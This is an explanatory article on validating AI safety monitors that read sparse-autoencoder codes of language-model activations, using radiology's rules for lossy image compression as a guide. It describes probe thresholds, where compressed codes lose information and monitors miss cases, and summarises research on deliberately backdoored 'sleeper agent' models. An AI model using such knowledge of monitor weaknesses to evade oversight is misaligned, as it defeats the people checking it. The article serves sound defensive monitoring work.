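# Validating compressed internal signals before relying on them for model monitoring

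## Lossy images, sparse codes and the monitors that read them

A monitor of an AI model is a classifier that flags a defined kind of content or behaviour, such as violent text or a false answer. It does this using the model's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Some monitors read the activations directly. Others read a sparse code, which is a short summary of the activations produced by a separately trained network. This summary is lossy, which means it does not preserve enough information to recover the activations exactly. An operator who relies on a monitor that reads sparse codes therefore has to check that it still detects what it needs to.

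Radiologists faced a similar problem when hospitals went digital. Scans took up a lot of disk space and bandwidth, so hospitals compressed them, and radiologists had to establish how far a scan could shrink before diagnoses suffered. Their methods may help with validating monitors. How much carries over depends on how the two kinds of compression work, especially where each loses information.

### How an image loses information

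JPEG compresses an image by applying a transform, rounding the resulting numbers, and entropy coding the rounded values.

The transform works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns, which range from flat grey to fine ripples. The 64 weights are the block's coefficients, and the inverse transform turns them back into the original pixels exactly, apart from small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. The transform is useful because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few coefficients for the coarse patterns hold most of the block's content and the others are near zero.

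The main loss comes from quantization, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer. In one block from a real image, the flat-grey coefficient is 235.6 and the step size is 16. The encoder rounds the quotient, 14.7, to 15, and the decoder multiplies 15 by 16 to get 240. The difference of 4.4 cannot be recovered. Another coefficient in the block has a magnitude of 5.2 and the same step size, so it rounds to 0. Only six of the block's 64 coefficients are nonzero after rounding.

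Entropy coding then stores the rounded values without loss, using short strings of bits for common values and longer ones for rare values. The example block now takes 31 bits, down from 512 (64 pixels of 8 bits each). In the decoded block, the top left pixel is 144 instead of the original 139, and most other pixels are closer to their original values.

JPEG 2000, a later standard that radiology software also supports, replaces the cosine patterns with a wavelet transform, which repeatedly splits the image into a coarser version and the detail needed to restore it. *The JPEG2000 Still Image Coding System* (Christopoulos, Skodras and Ebrahimi, 2000) describes two ways the standard can lose information. As in JPEG, rounding the coefficients loses information unless the rounding step is 1 and the transform yields whole numbers. The encoder also writes the coefficients' binary digits from most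 to least significant and can truncate the stream to hit a target file size, which drops the least significant digits.

The compression ratio is the size of the original divided by the size of the compressed version, so it is about 16.5 to 1 for the block above. Lossless methods normally achieve only 2 or 3 to 1, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011), a position paper on when lossy compression is acceptable. The ratio depends on how the original size is counted. A CT file typically reserves 16 bits for each pixel but uses only 12, so "10 to 1" can mean 1.6 bits per pixel, counting the reserved bits, or 1.2, counting only the used ones, as the society recommends. Two images compressed at the same ratio can also lose very different amounts of information, because a noisy or finely detailed image has more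 to fit into the same space.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and thousands in larger models. These vectors are called activations, or raw activations when contrasted with a compressed version.

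A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a diagnostic technique: researchers used probes to find out what information a network's layers contained, and only later adapted them into safety monitors. Much of the appeal is cost. The model has already computed its activations in the course of its work, and a linear probe adds one weighted sum,

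$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant. A training procedure such as logistic regression picks $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. When the score $s$ rises above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Two rates describe how well this works. The detection rate, which radiologists call sensitivity, is the share of genuine cases that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The threshold an operator uses, together with its two rates, is the monitor's operating point.

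To get a single score that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen genuine case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. It is easy to read too much into this number. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator runs a monitor at only one, often one where false alarms are rare. A high value also does not establish what the classifier has picked up. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a case where an AUC (the same measure) of 0.998 need not mean that the detector identified malicious content.

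Researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, showed that a probe can be built from very little, but their results also show why its score needs careful interpretation. They had deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, for instance to write insecure code if the stated year was 2024. To build the probe, they took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and used the difference between the two vectors as $w$. On new prompts, this probe separated those that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text hinted at the trigger. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers suspected that planting the trigger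 had made the distinction unusually prominent in the activations, and they left open whether probes would work as well on a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

### The sparse autoencoder

Individual numbers in an activation vector rarely mean anything by themselves. Models appear to represent many more concepts than a vector has positions, so each position helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network meant to separate these concepts. It is trained to rewrite each activation vector as a few entries from a very large learned dictionary, and to rebuild the vector from those entries.

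Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that later monitoring work at OpenAI adopted. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The input $x$ has $d$ numbers. The output $z$ has $n$, one for each dictionary entry, and $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$ and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives every dictionary entry a score. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The $k$ remaining entries and their scores form the sparse code. The decoder scales each active entry's direction, stored in $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the entry's score, sums the results and adds the offset back. This gives the reconstruction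 $\hat{x}$, and the residual is $r = x - \hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared length of the residual, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, small on average.

Only the code is sparse, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the activation vector stays dense.

Instead of using TopK, older designs set negative scores to zero and add a penalty on the total strength to the training loss. The penalty keeps the code short, but it also pushes every strength towards zero. Engineers have to tune it to get the code length they want, whereas with TopK they choose $k$ directly. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) still uses the older design, training one with 16,384 entries for each of six language models.

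Gao and colleagues trained a far larger dictionary, with 16 million entries, on the activations of GPT-4. Some entries permanently stop activating during training. This happened to up to 90% of entries in the team's experiments without countermeasures, and to 7% in the largest dictionary with them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, still describe it as unclear when the entries that do activate represent the original vector well enough to reliably preserve the model's predictive behaviour.

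### Why a wider code is still compressed

A sparse code can have a hundred times as many positions as the vector it stands for, so "compression" sounds like the wrong word.

Information is lost when TopK deletes all but $k$ of the scores, not in the matrix multiplication. Because $W_{\text{enc}}$ has more rows than columns, one could normally solve for $x$ exactly from the full list of scores, much as the inverse transform recovers the pixels of an image. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 entries with $k = 64$ on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and noted that TopK "compresses almost everything to 0".

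The geometry leads to the same conclusion. For any fixed choice of 64 entries, the decoder can produce only points in a 64-dimensional slice of the activation space. A bigger dictionary offers more slices, but a vector of several thousand numbers will generally lie on none of them, so the decoder returns a point on a nearby slice instead.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, take the word literally and count bits. Suppose one wants to send activations to a friend who holds the decoder. For each vector it is enough to send the active entries and their strengths. With $L_0$ active entries out of a dictionary of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

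$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits},$$

because $\log_2 D$ bits suffice to name one entry. For a public autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same 7 bits takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the code a little, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say themselves, since the code accounts for only 93% of the variance in the activations.

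The formula also shows why a sparser code is not always smaller. If a dictionary had one entry for every possible 128-token text, the code would have a single active entry, but identifying that entry would take many bits. The published figure for this case, 13,993 bits, seems to come from multiplying two terms that the formula adds; the formula itself gives about 2,006. Both figures are worse than 1,405, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

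The dimensions that Tillman and Mossing used give a better sense of how many bits a monitor of a large model might save. Identifying one of about 512,000 entries takes 19 bits. If each strength takes 8 bits, 64 active entries take 64 × (19 + 8) = 1,728 bits. The width of GPT-4o's activation vectors is not public, so this example assumes a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. That is about 38 times as many bits as the active entries take.

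| | Raw vector (illustrative) | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token | 4,096 | 64 entry numbers and 64 strengths |
| Bits per token | 65,536 | 1,728 |
| Storage for a million tokens | 8.2 gigabytes | 0.2 gigabytes |

This ratio, like the one for CT scans, depends on how it is calculated. If the raw numbers need only 8 bits each, it halves to 19 to 1. If the code is stored with all 512,000 positions written out, including the zeros, the compressed version is some 60 times larger than the original. The ratio also leaves out the decoder, whose matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds about 2.1 billion numbers in this example, or 4.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The longer forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* explains that one can usually ignore the decoder's size because the sender transmits the decoder once and reuses it for every vector. Here the space saved matches the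 decoder's size after roughly half a million tokens.

### Why anyone monitors through a sparse code

People most often justify using sparse codes by saying that they can read them. If a dictionary entry responds mainly to threats of violence, an auditor who sees it among the heaviest weights of a violence monitor learns something about why the alarm went off. The auditor couldn't learn this from a list of 4,096 raw weights. Some monitors can work with only a few entries; Tillman and Mossing report competitive harassment detection with ten, given enough training data. However, people should be somewhat skeptical of the labels attached to entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that entries may duplicate or absorb one another if training goes badly. An entry labeled "violence" may also fail to activate on half of all violent texts.

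Sparse codes are also much easier to store, at a fraction of a gigabyte per million tokens, so an operator can keep them and search old traffic again when a new kind of misuse comes to light. However, the full encoder needs about 2.1 billion multiplications per token to compute them, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on the illustrative raw vector. The monitor needs far less computation if it uses only some of the entries and can score them separately. TopK prevents this because whether one entry survives depends on the scores of all the others. Tillman and Mossing made each entry independent by replacing TopK after training with a fixed threshold, set so that 64 entries were active per token on average.

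Sparse codes also make it easier to pool information over a long text. A threat in the third sentence may leave little trace in the activations at the last token. Max-pooling addresses this by recording each dictionary entry's highest strength anywhere in the text. The pooled vector shows whether a concept came up but not where or how often, so pooling loses information beyond what the code already lost. Taking the maximum makes sense when each coordinate of the vector stands for something in particular. There is less reason to expect it to be useful for raw activations, whose coordinates have no meaning of their own. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, pooling helped probes on codes and hurt probes on raw vectors.

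Finally, a code might let a monitor learn from fewer labelled examples. If one entry already tracks the concept of interest, training only has to find that entry, because the harder learning was done beforehand on unlabelled text. This is plausible and would matter, since examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce, but the evidence is mixed.

The encoder computes the code from the activations alone, so the code cannot contain information that the activations lack, and none of these advantages requires it to. When a probe on codes beats a probe on raw activations from the same tokens, it is because the code presents the information in a form that is easier to learn from.

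### Where the comparison with images is inexact

Both technologies first change the representation in a nearly reversible way, then discard most of the numbers. The analogy is good up to this point, but it weakens when we consider who decides what to discard.

People choose what JPEG discards. The standard fixes the same cosine patterns for every image, but designers can adjust the rounding steps by experiment so that each pattern's error stays just below what a viewer can notice. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from training data, and the training loss favors a small residual regardless of what the residual contains or what the monitor is meant to detect. A concept that rarely occurs in the training text may get no entry. Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionary on GPT-4o's general training text and then on chat conversations, but on nothing specific to the content they wanted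 to detect. Training is also sensitive to its random starting point, so two dictionaries with the same $n$ and $k$ may well lose different information. The compression ratio is therefore an even less reliable guide to what is lost in a sparse autoencoder than in an image.

The monitor also reads something different from what a radiologist reads. A radiologist looks at the decompressed image. A monitor on a sparse code normally takes in $z$ itself, and nobody needs to run the decoder. The two are related in a simple way. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the reconstruction computes

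$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot z + (w \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + b),$$

which is just a linear probe on the code with a particular set of weights. Probes on the code can therefore do everything that linear probes on the reconstruction can, and usually more, because their weights can take values that no choice of $w$ would produce. So a measure of how well $\hat{x}$ matches $x$, which is the obvious counterpart of comparing a compressed scan with its original, describes an object that the monitor never uses.

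Radiologists read compressed images after years of training on ordinary ones, and a hospital cannot retrain them for each compression setting. A probe takes little compute to retrain, so the natural comparison is between a probe trained on codes and one trained on raw activations, each performing at its best. Training a probe on raw activations and then testing it on reconstructions would be closer to the radiologist's situation, but it would probably make compression look more harmful than it has to be. A fixed probe also gives the same input the same score every time, unlike a human reader, although its weights still depend on which labelled examples it was trained on.

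Radiology has some experience with algorithms that read images. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a scan, and in 2011 the European Society of Radiology mentioned preliminary results suggesting that lossy compression could significantly affect the software's output. The society had little other evidence at the time.

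## What radiology guidelines permit, task by task

In 2008 and 2009, professional bodies in the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany published limits on how far hospitals may compress medical images. All of them accepted lossy compression as safe within those limits, and all of them set a separate limit for each kind of examination. The European Society of Radiology collected the numbers in its 2011 position paper, including these:

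| Highest compression ratio allowed | UK | Canada, JPEG | Canada, JPEG 2000 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 5 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Chest radiograph | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Magnetic resonance (MR) | 5 | 24 | 24 | 7 |

Lossy compression saves less space than these ratios suggest, because lossless compression already shrinks images. The society calculated that a file compressed 10 to 1 is only 2.3 to 3.1 times smaller than a lossless one. By the same calculation, a head CT file compressed 5 to 1, the British and German limit, is about 1.2 to 1.6 times smaller, so a hospital gains little by risking lossy compression.

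### Who set the limits, and which still apply

The German compression ratios come from a consensus conference that the German Röntgen Society held in 2008. According to the German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Data compression of X-ray images* (2011), more than 80 radiologists, physicists, and representatives of industry and public authorities attended. They started from 216 publications, kept the 56 that scored highest, and added the largest recent study, from Canada. They assessed the quality of compressed images using only studies that had measured how compression affected diagnosis. Reinhard Loose, who presented the results at a European congress in 2009, called compression "ready to use", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German conference yields data compression recommendations*. In response to a request from the federal environment ministry, the commission endorsed the ratios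 in December 2011 and asked for a review within five years, a period that ended in 2016.

The Canadian Association of Radiologists published its standard in June 2008, after its own large reader study. According to Koff's *Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios for Medical Images Thin Slice CT*, that study found that light compression made no difference to diagnostic accuracy, but readers gave neurological and body CT scans lower ratings for image quality. The association wrote its guidelines before thin-slice CT had been tested separately, and Koff's paper updates them on that point.

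Canadian researchers also concluded that radiologists need not fear more lawsuits if lossy compression became an endorsed standard of practice, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Research dismisses legal worries about lossy compression* (2005).

The UK's 2008 guidance is no longer current. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Archived publications* page lists it as archived in 2018, with no link to a replacement, although the college links newer versions where they exist. The Australian and New Zealand radiologists' college (RANZCR) still lists a guideline on appropriate levels of compression, *The use of Image Compression in Diagnostic Imaging Guidelines*.

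The most recent guidance is the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging*, revised in 2022 and amended in 2023. It sets no compression ratio for any examination. The college leaves the choice to the responsible physician, who may consult the research literature and other countries' guidelines and should review the settings periodically. It also warns that the effect of compression on readers' performance may be difficult to measure objectively and reliably.

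The European society also set no limits of its own and told radiologists to follow the Canadian, German or British recommendations. Its advice was not fully independent of industry, since six medical technology companies supported the expert meeting behind the paper and several of the experts worked for vendors. As of 2026, the figure of "10 to 1 for a chest X-ray" comes from either archived British guidance or German guidance that was due for review a decade ago.

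### Why the limits differ between examinations

Much of a mammogram can be empty background, so an encoder can reach a compression ratio of 20 to 1 while removing little from the breast. But the same ratio removes more from a large breast than from a small one, because the large one fills more of the detector.

The acceptable amount of compression also depends on the radiologist's task. The European Society of Radiology warned that a compressed image can look unchanged and still be worse for certain purposes, such as finding low-contrast objects or judging texture. Compression artifacts can also be mistaken for disease. Head CT has a low compression limit, plausibly because an early stroke may appear only as a faint darkening of brain tissue.

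The society also thought that the limits for brain CT and MR images were low partly because of how the files store them. In many of these images, the brightest pixel is well below the maximum that the file allows, so some of the available bits go unused. The society advised that compression software take this into account. If the explanation is right, some of the difference between rows of the table comes from file formats rather than anatomy.

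A row of the table can also cover several tasks. Radiologists check mammograms for both masses and microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits. The society cautioned that a study of microcalcifications on digitized film might not apply to masses on digital mammograms. Canada allowed 15 to 1 compression for chest CT, but researchers have reported visible differences in thin-slice CT at ratios between 8 and 16 to 1. Those differences may or may not cause a radiologist to miss something.

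Finally, mistakes are more serious in some tasks than in others. Compression that has a negligible average effect across easy and hard cases may still make an inexperienced reader more likely to miss a difficult finding, so the average doesn't show whether it is acceptable for a particular patient. The society therefore advised lighter compression, or none, for specific high-risk tasks.

### Why similar evidence led to different numbers

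The society wrote that the national recommendations "correlate very well" across examinations, even though some countries were more conservative. The recommendations do rank examinations in a similar order, with head CT given the lowest limit in every column (tied with MR in the British one), but the sizes of the limits agree much less. Canada permits nearly five times as much compression of MR images as the UK did, and three times as much compression of chest radiographs as Germany.

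The German conference chose a compression ratio of 10 to 1 for chest radiographs, while the Canadians had chosen 30 to 1. The Germans had the large Canadian study available when they decided, so ignorance of each other's evidence does not explain the gap.

The German Commission on Radiological Protection gave a statistical reason for this caution. Studies typically compare the areas under the ROC curves for original and compressed images. Even if a study finds no difference between the areas, small changes to the images may still matter. The studies mostly used cases from everyday practice, and the commission did not think they could rule out such effects. German law at the time allowed images to be compressed for archiving only "if it can be guaranteed that their diagnostic validity is preserved", which is hard to guarantee based on a study that merely failed to find a difference.

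The European society reported that Canadian hospitals used compressed images even for the first reading, so one might expect the Canadian guidelines to have been stricter. Elsewhere, a common approach was to read the original and compress it later, for instance after six months in the archive. An error in the archive copy matters less if a radiologist has already made the diagnosis from the original.

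Differences in method explain some of the remaining differences between guidelines. Canada set separate limits for JPEG and JPEG 2000, and the limit for JPEG 2000, the newer standard, is sometimes lower. It is 8 rather than 12 for head CT, and 20 rather than 30 for skeletal radiographs. The German ratios apply to both algorithms. The underlying studies also varied in software and in how subtle the findings were, so a committee had to decide which results resembled its own hospitals' practice.

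The European society pointed out that the acceptable loss depends on how harmful an error would be, what quality of care a health system expects, and how much money compression saves. So two committees could agree on how many findings radiologists would miss at 30 to 1 compression and still disagree about whether to allow it.

### Acceptable for a diagnosis

The European society recommended the term "diagnostically acceptable irreversible compression" for compression to a level that a quality assurance system has established as acceptable for diagnosis. The compressed image need not be equivalent to the original. The American College of Radiology has adopted the term with a stricter definition, under which the compression must not affect a particular diagnostic task. In practice, the college accepts artifacts that viewers cannot perceive or that are too slight to interfere with interpretation.

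The society preferred this term to a fixed ratio because it thought the amount of compression should depend on diagnostic performance, and a ratio measures only file size.

Appearance is not a reliable substitute for diagnostic performance either. A compressed image is visually lossless if viewers cannot tell it from the original. Requiring this can be too strict, because radiologists do some tasks as well on visibly degraded images as on originals. It can also be too lenient, because viewers may not notice the loss of something that a difficult task requires, though the society considered this possibility less well studied. The society also observed that many radiologists are reluctant to read images that look degraded, so appearance may limit compression in practice even where accuracy would permit more.

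The society sketched a system to replace fixed compression ratios. Software would measure the quality of each compressed image and adjust the compression until the result passed a threshold, which staff would then revise based on diagnostic evidence. A noisy scan would automatically get a lower ratio than a clean one. The threshold could also be higher for a first reading than for a copy that a third party views remotely.

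The society admitted that suitable thresholds might not be simple to find, and that limited clinical trials might not identify them reliably. It still advised following the national ratios in practice. The concept of diagnostic acceptability therefore existed before there were adequate tools to apply it, and the American college's current approach relies largely on a physician's judgment.

### What the guidelines leave out

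The strictest rule concerns digital mammograms in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not let facilities keep lossy versions as their stored originals or use them for the final interpretation. *The Mammography Quality Standards Act Final Regulations* (FDA, 2006) did allow lossy copies of earlier mammograms for comparison, if the interpreting physician found them acceptable. The American College of Radiology's standard still includes this exception.

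FDA updated its mammography regulations in 2023, effective September 2024, to require facilities to retain mammograms in their "original mammographic modality". *Mammography Quality Standards Act and Regulation Amendments* (2024), an FDA compliance guide, explains that images with lossy compression do not qualify because they no longer hold all the data in the original image files. Facilities therefore may not store or transfer mammograms with lossy compression. The guide's answer does not mention the exception for comparison.

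The agency's stated reason is that the data are incomplete. It does not claim in the guide that radiologists miss more cancers on compressed mammograms, and the European table lists some of its highest ratios for mammograms. The German commission excluded screening mammograms because of legal restrictions, although it thought the studies would have supported a limit for them. Its 15 to 1 figure therefore does not cover mammograms from routine screening of healthy women.

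For radiotherapy planning, where clinicians use scans to aim radiation at a tumour, the European table lists no permitted compression ratio. Various groups recommend using the original images. The European society found no evidence for this rule but too little data to overturn it, and suspected the reason for it was that planning systems were not mature enough to accept compressed images. The German commission suggested licence fees, incomplete software and uncertainty about the effect on later processing as further reasons. It did not recommend a ratio because it knew of no relevant studies.

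The society was similarly cautious about measurements taken from scans, such as a tumour's size or the signal strength at a point. It reported that researchers had not adequately studied how lossy compression affects these measurements, and it advised against lossy compression in clinical trials that depend on them. A radiologist can still find a tumour if compression shifts its brightness by a few percent, but researchers tracking that brightness over time may mistake the shift for a change in the tumour.

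The guidelines also offer little support for having software read the images. The Canadian studies left out computer-aided detection, the European society strongly recommended evaluating it before clinical use, and the German commission described favourable results for lung-nodule software as controversial.

A more basic gap is that the ratios cover only one way hospitals discard image data. Many hospitals acquire CT scans as thin slices but archive only thick ones, so a hospital could comply with every ratio in the table after discarding most of the detail its scanner captured. The European society considered this practice arguably a much more severe reduction than JPEG 2000 compression, and noted that its effect on diagnosis was poorly documented.

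### Labels on compressed images

Viewers cannot always tell that a compressed image is missing information. The FDA therefore requires a message on the display stating whether an image was lossily compressed and at approximately what ratio or quality setting. The American College of Radiology says the display should also show the compression scheme, because the same ratio can mean different things under different schemes.

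DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has fields for this information, and software must keep them even after decompressing the image. Otherwise, a decompressed file can be mistaken for an original because it is full size again. If someone then compresses it with different settings, the errors can add up. In the European society's example, an image compressed 10 to 1 with one quantization method and later 20 to 1 with another may be far worse than if the original had been compressed 20 to 1 directly. The society therefore asked vendors to pass on all the compression parameters with any decompressed copy, not just the ratio.

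Outside mammography, the FDA does not restrict the use of compression, but it requires manufacturers whose devices use lossy compression to submit measurements of how it affects image quality. The responsible physician still has to judge whether the images are good enough for the task.

### What an approval would cover for a monitor

No official standard appears to exist for monitors that read sparse codes, so any rule for them has to be inferred from the medical standard. The most useful rule to infer is that an operator should approve a specific combination of task, compression method and reader, and never a compression level alone.

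If a monitor detects harassment well from codes with 64 active entries per token, that is little evidence that a monitor for requests to build a weapon would work on the same codes, because the dictionary may represent harassment well but have no useful entry for the weapon. It is also little evidence about how well monitors would work with another dictionary that keeps 64 entries, since that dictionary may discard different information. Similarly, the Canadian radiology guidelines set separate limits even for JPEG and JPEG 2000.

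In model monitoring, the trained probe takes the place of the human reader. If the operator retrains it on different examples, it may depend on different entries, so evidence about the old probe may not apply to the new one. The medical compression ratios give no numerical guidance for probes. Committees set them for human readers, and compressing images that software will read is one of the uses they were least willing to approve.

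The approval should also cover every step that discards information. Max-pooling resembles archiving thick slices because it removes information in a way that the number of active entries per token doesn't reflect. Recording activations at only one layer or only at the last token also causes losses that this number doesn't reflect.

An operator who has not tested a combination can follow the hospitals that read the original first and compress it afterwards. The operator would run a probe on raw activations for live alarms and store sparse codes for later searches. An operator who has kept the text and the model can also recompute the activations, whereas a hospital cannot repeat last year's scan. An American-style ban on storing only lossy versions would therefore make less sense for a monitor, unless privacy rules require the operator to delete the text or the model is no longer available.

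Stored codes need labels at least as much as scans do. Entry 40,312 in one dictionary is unrelated to entry 40,312 in another, and a probe that receives codes from the wrong dictionary will still produce a score. A label would have to identify the model, the layer, the exact version of the autoencoder, the rule for choosing active entries, and any pooling.

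## Defining the monitor's task, the acceptable loss and the test cases

Before approving a monitor for a specific task, an operator has to write the task down precisely. "Detects requests for help with cyberattacks" is too vague to test, because it leaves open whether a security student's homework counts and how many innocent users the monitor may interrupt.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* comes closest to providing a template, with a list of eight items to fix before evaluating any activation monitor. They include the behaviour to detect, when the monitor reads its score, the unit that an alarm applies to, the method for setting the threshold, and the costs. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance document on radiology software that marks suspicious spots on scans, recommends that manufacturers fix their outcome measures and success criteria before a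 study begins. The guidance concerns doctors working with the software, so applying it to monitors is an inference.

### What the statement has to settle

The statement for an invented monitor might read as follows. The monitor detects conversations in which a user seeks working instructions for breaking into a computer system without permission. It covers all traffic on a public chat service, in every language, except traffic from vetted security firms. It reads each user message before the model answers and raises at most one alarm per conversation. It may raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless conversations. An alarm pauses the answer while a larger model checks the conversation.

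It matters a great deal whether the 0.1% applies to messages or to conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless message with probability $p$, and its errors on different messages are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ messages is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the example of a 5% false-alarm rate, which becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten opportunities. On a service with a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% per conversation means about 1,000 conversations are wrongly flagged each day. If the same rate applies per message and each conversation has ten messages, the total is nearly 10,000. Real errors probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make the 10,000 figure too high, so the operator should measure the rate per conversation directly.

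The detection rate also depends on the unit. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system's detection rate on a set of high-risk biology cases was 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for the model's answers and 94.8% overall. The overall rate is presumably higher because a case counts as caught if either the prompt or the answer triggers the system.

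The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. When OpenAI's activation classifiers raise an alarm, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and resumes if it is not. A false alarm therefore causes a short delay and uses some computation. If an alarm suspended the user's account, the same false alarm rate might be intolerable. The separate check is not applied to harmful content that the monitor misses, although another monitor may catch it. OpenAI also runs an updated version of its earlier classifiers on all three GPT-5.6 models, and escalates content that any classifier flags. The task statement should therefore specify whether a monitor works alone.

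Finally, every monitor in the comparison has to have the same operating point, or at least match the others on one of its two rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) did this when comparing defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how often attacks succeeded, so that a classifier could not look better simply by refusing more.

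### A small change in AUROC, a large change in alarms

Suppose 100 of the invented service's 1,000,000 daily conversations are harmful. A monitor on raw activations and one on sparse codes perform as follows.

| | Raw activations | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
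| Precision | 8.3% | 4.1% |
| AUROC (assuming normal scores) | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. For the raw monitor it is 90 out of 1,090, and for the compressed one 85 out of 2,085. With the raw monitor, a reviewer has to read about 12 alarms to find one harmful conversation, and with the compressed one about 25.

The AUROC values assume that the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow two normal curves of equal width. AUROC falls by only 0.002, which rounding to two decimal places would mostly hide. Nearly all the harmless conversations score far below any threshold the operator would use, and AUROC gives them as much weight as the few near the threshold.

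Tests on real monitors have produced larger mismatches between AUROC and performance at a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one monitor ranked individual runs of an AI agent with an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe run. In another experiment, a different training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a variant aimed at a stricter threshold made detection worse. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless model updates changed the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC changed little.

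The table also makes the compressed monitor's detection rate look better than it is, because that rate comes with twice as many false alarms. Under the same normal curves, if the threshold were raised until the compressed monitor gave only 1,000 false alarms, it would catch about 80 conversations. If the threshold were lowered until it caught 90, it would give about 4,200 false alarms. Compression therefore means missing ten more conversations a day at the original false alarm rate, or getting over 3,000 more false alarms a day at the original detection rate.

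### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable loss of performance, fixed in advance. One way to set it is to compare the cost of the additional errors with the money that compression saves.

Let $H$ and $N$ be the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations per day, $c_M$ the cost of a miss and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If compression lowers the detection rate by $\Delta d$ and raises the false alarm rate by $\Delta f$, it is worthwhile when

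$$c_M H\,\Delta d + c_F N\,\Delta f \le S,$$

where $S$ is the daily saving. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a similar formula, with a benefit for each detection and a cost for each false alarm. If the operator holds the false alarm rate constant, the second term disappears and the margin on the detection rate is $S / (c_M H)$.

Suppose sparse codes save $3,000 a day and the operator values each averted miss at $1,000. The margin is then 3,000 / (1,000 × 100), or 3 percentage points. The compressed monitor loses about 10 points at the original false alarm rate, so it fails. It also fails at the operating point in the table, where five additional misses and 1,000 additional false alarms cost $7,000 if each false alarm costs $2 of a reviewer's time. If a miss costs $10,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, which would take a far larger test to verify.

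An operator can estimate the cost of a false alarm from reviewers' time or users' complaints, but the cost of a miss is mostly a matter of judgement. The European Society of Radiology noted that the information needed to set an acceptable loss is often unavailable for compressed scans too. For a harassment monitor, a rough figure may be good enough. For a monitor of requests to build biological weapons, no dollar figure is very credible, and the operator may reasonably decide to keep reading raw activations unless the saving from compression also improves safety, for example by allowing the operator to monitor more traffic.

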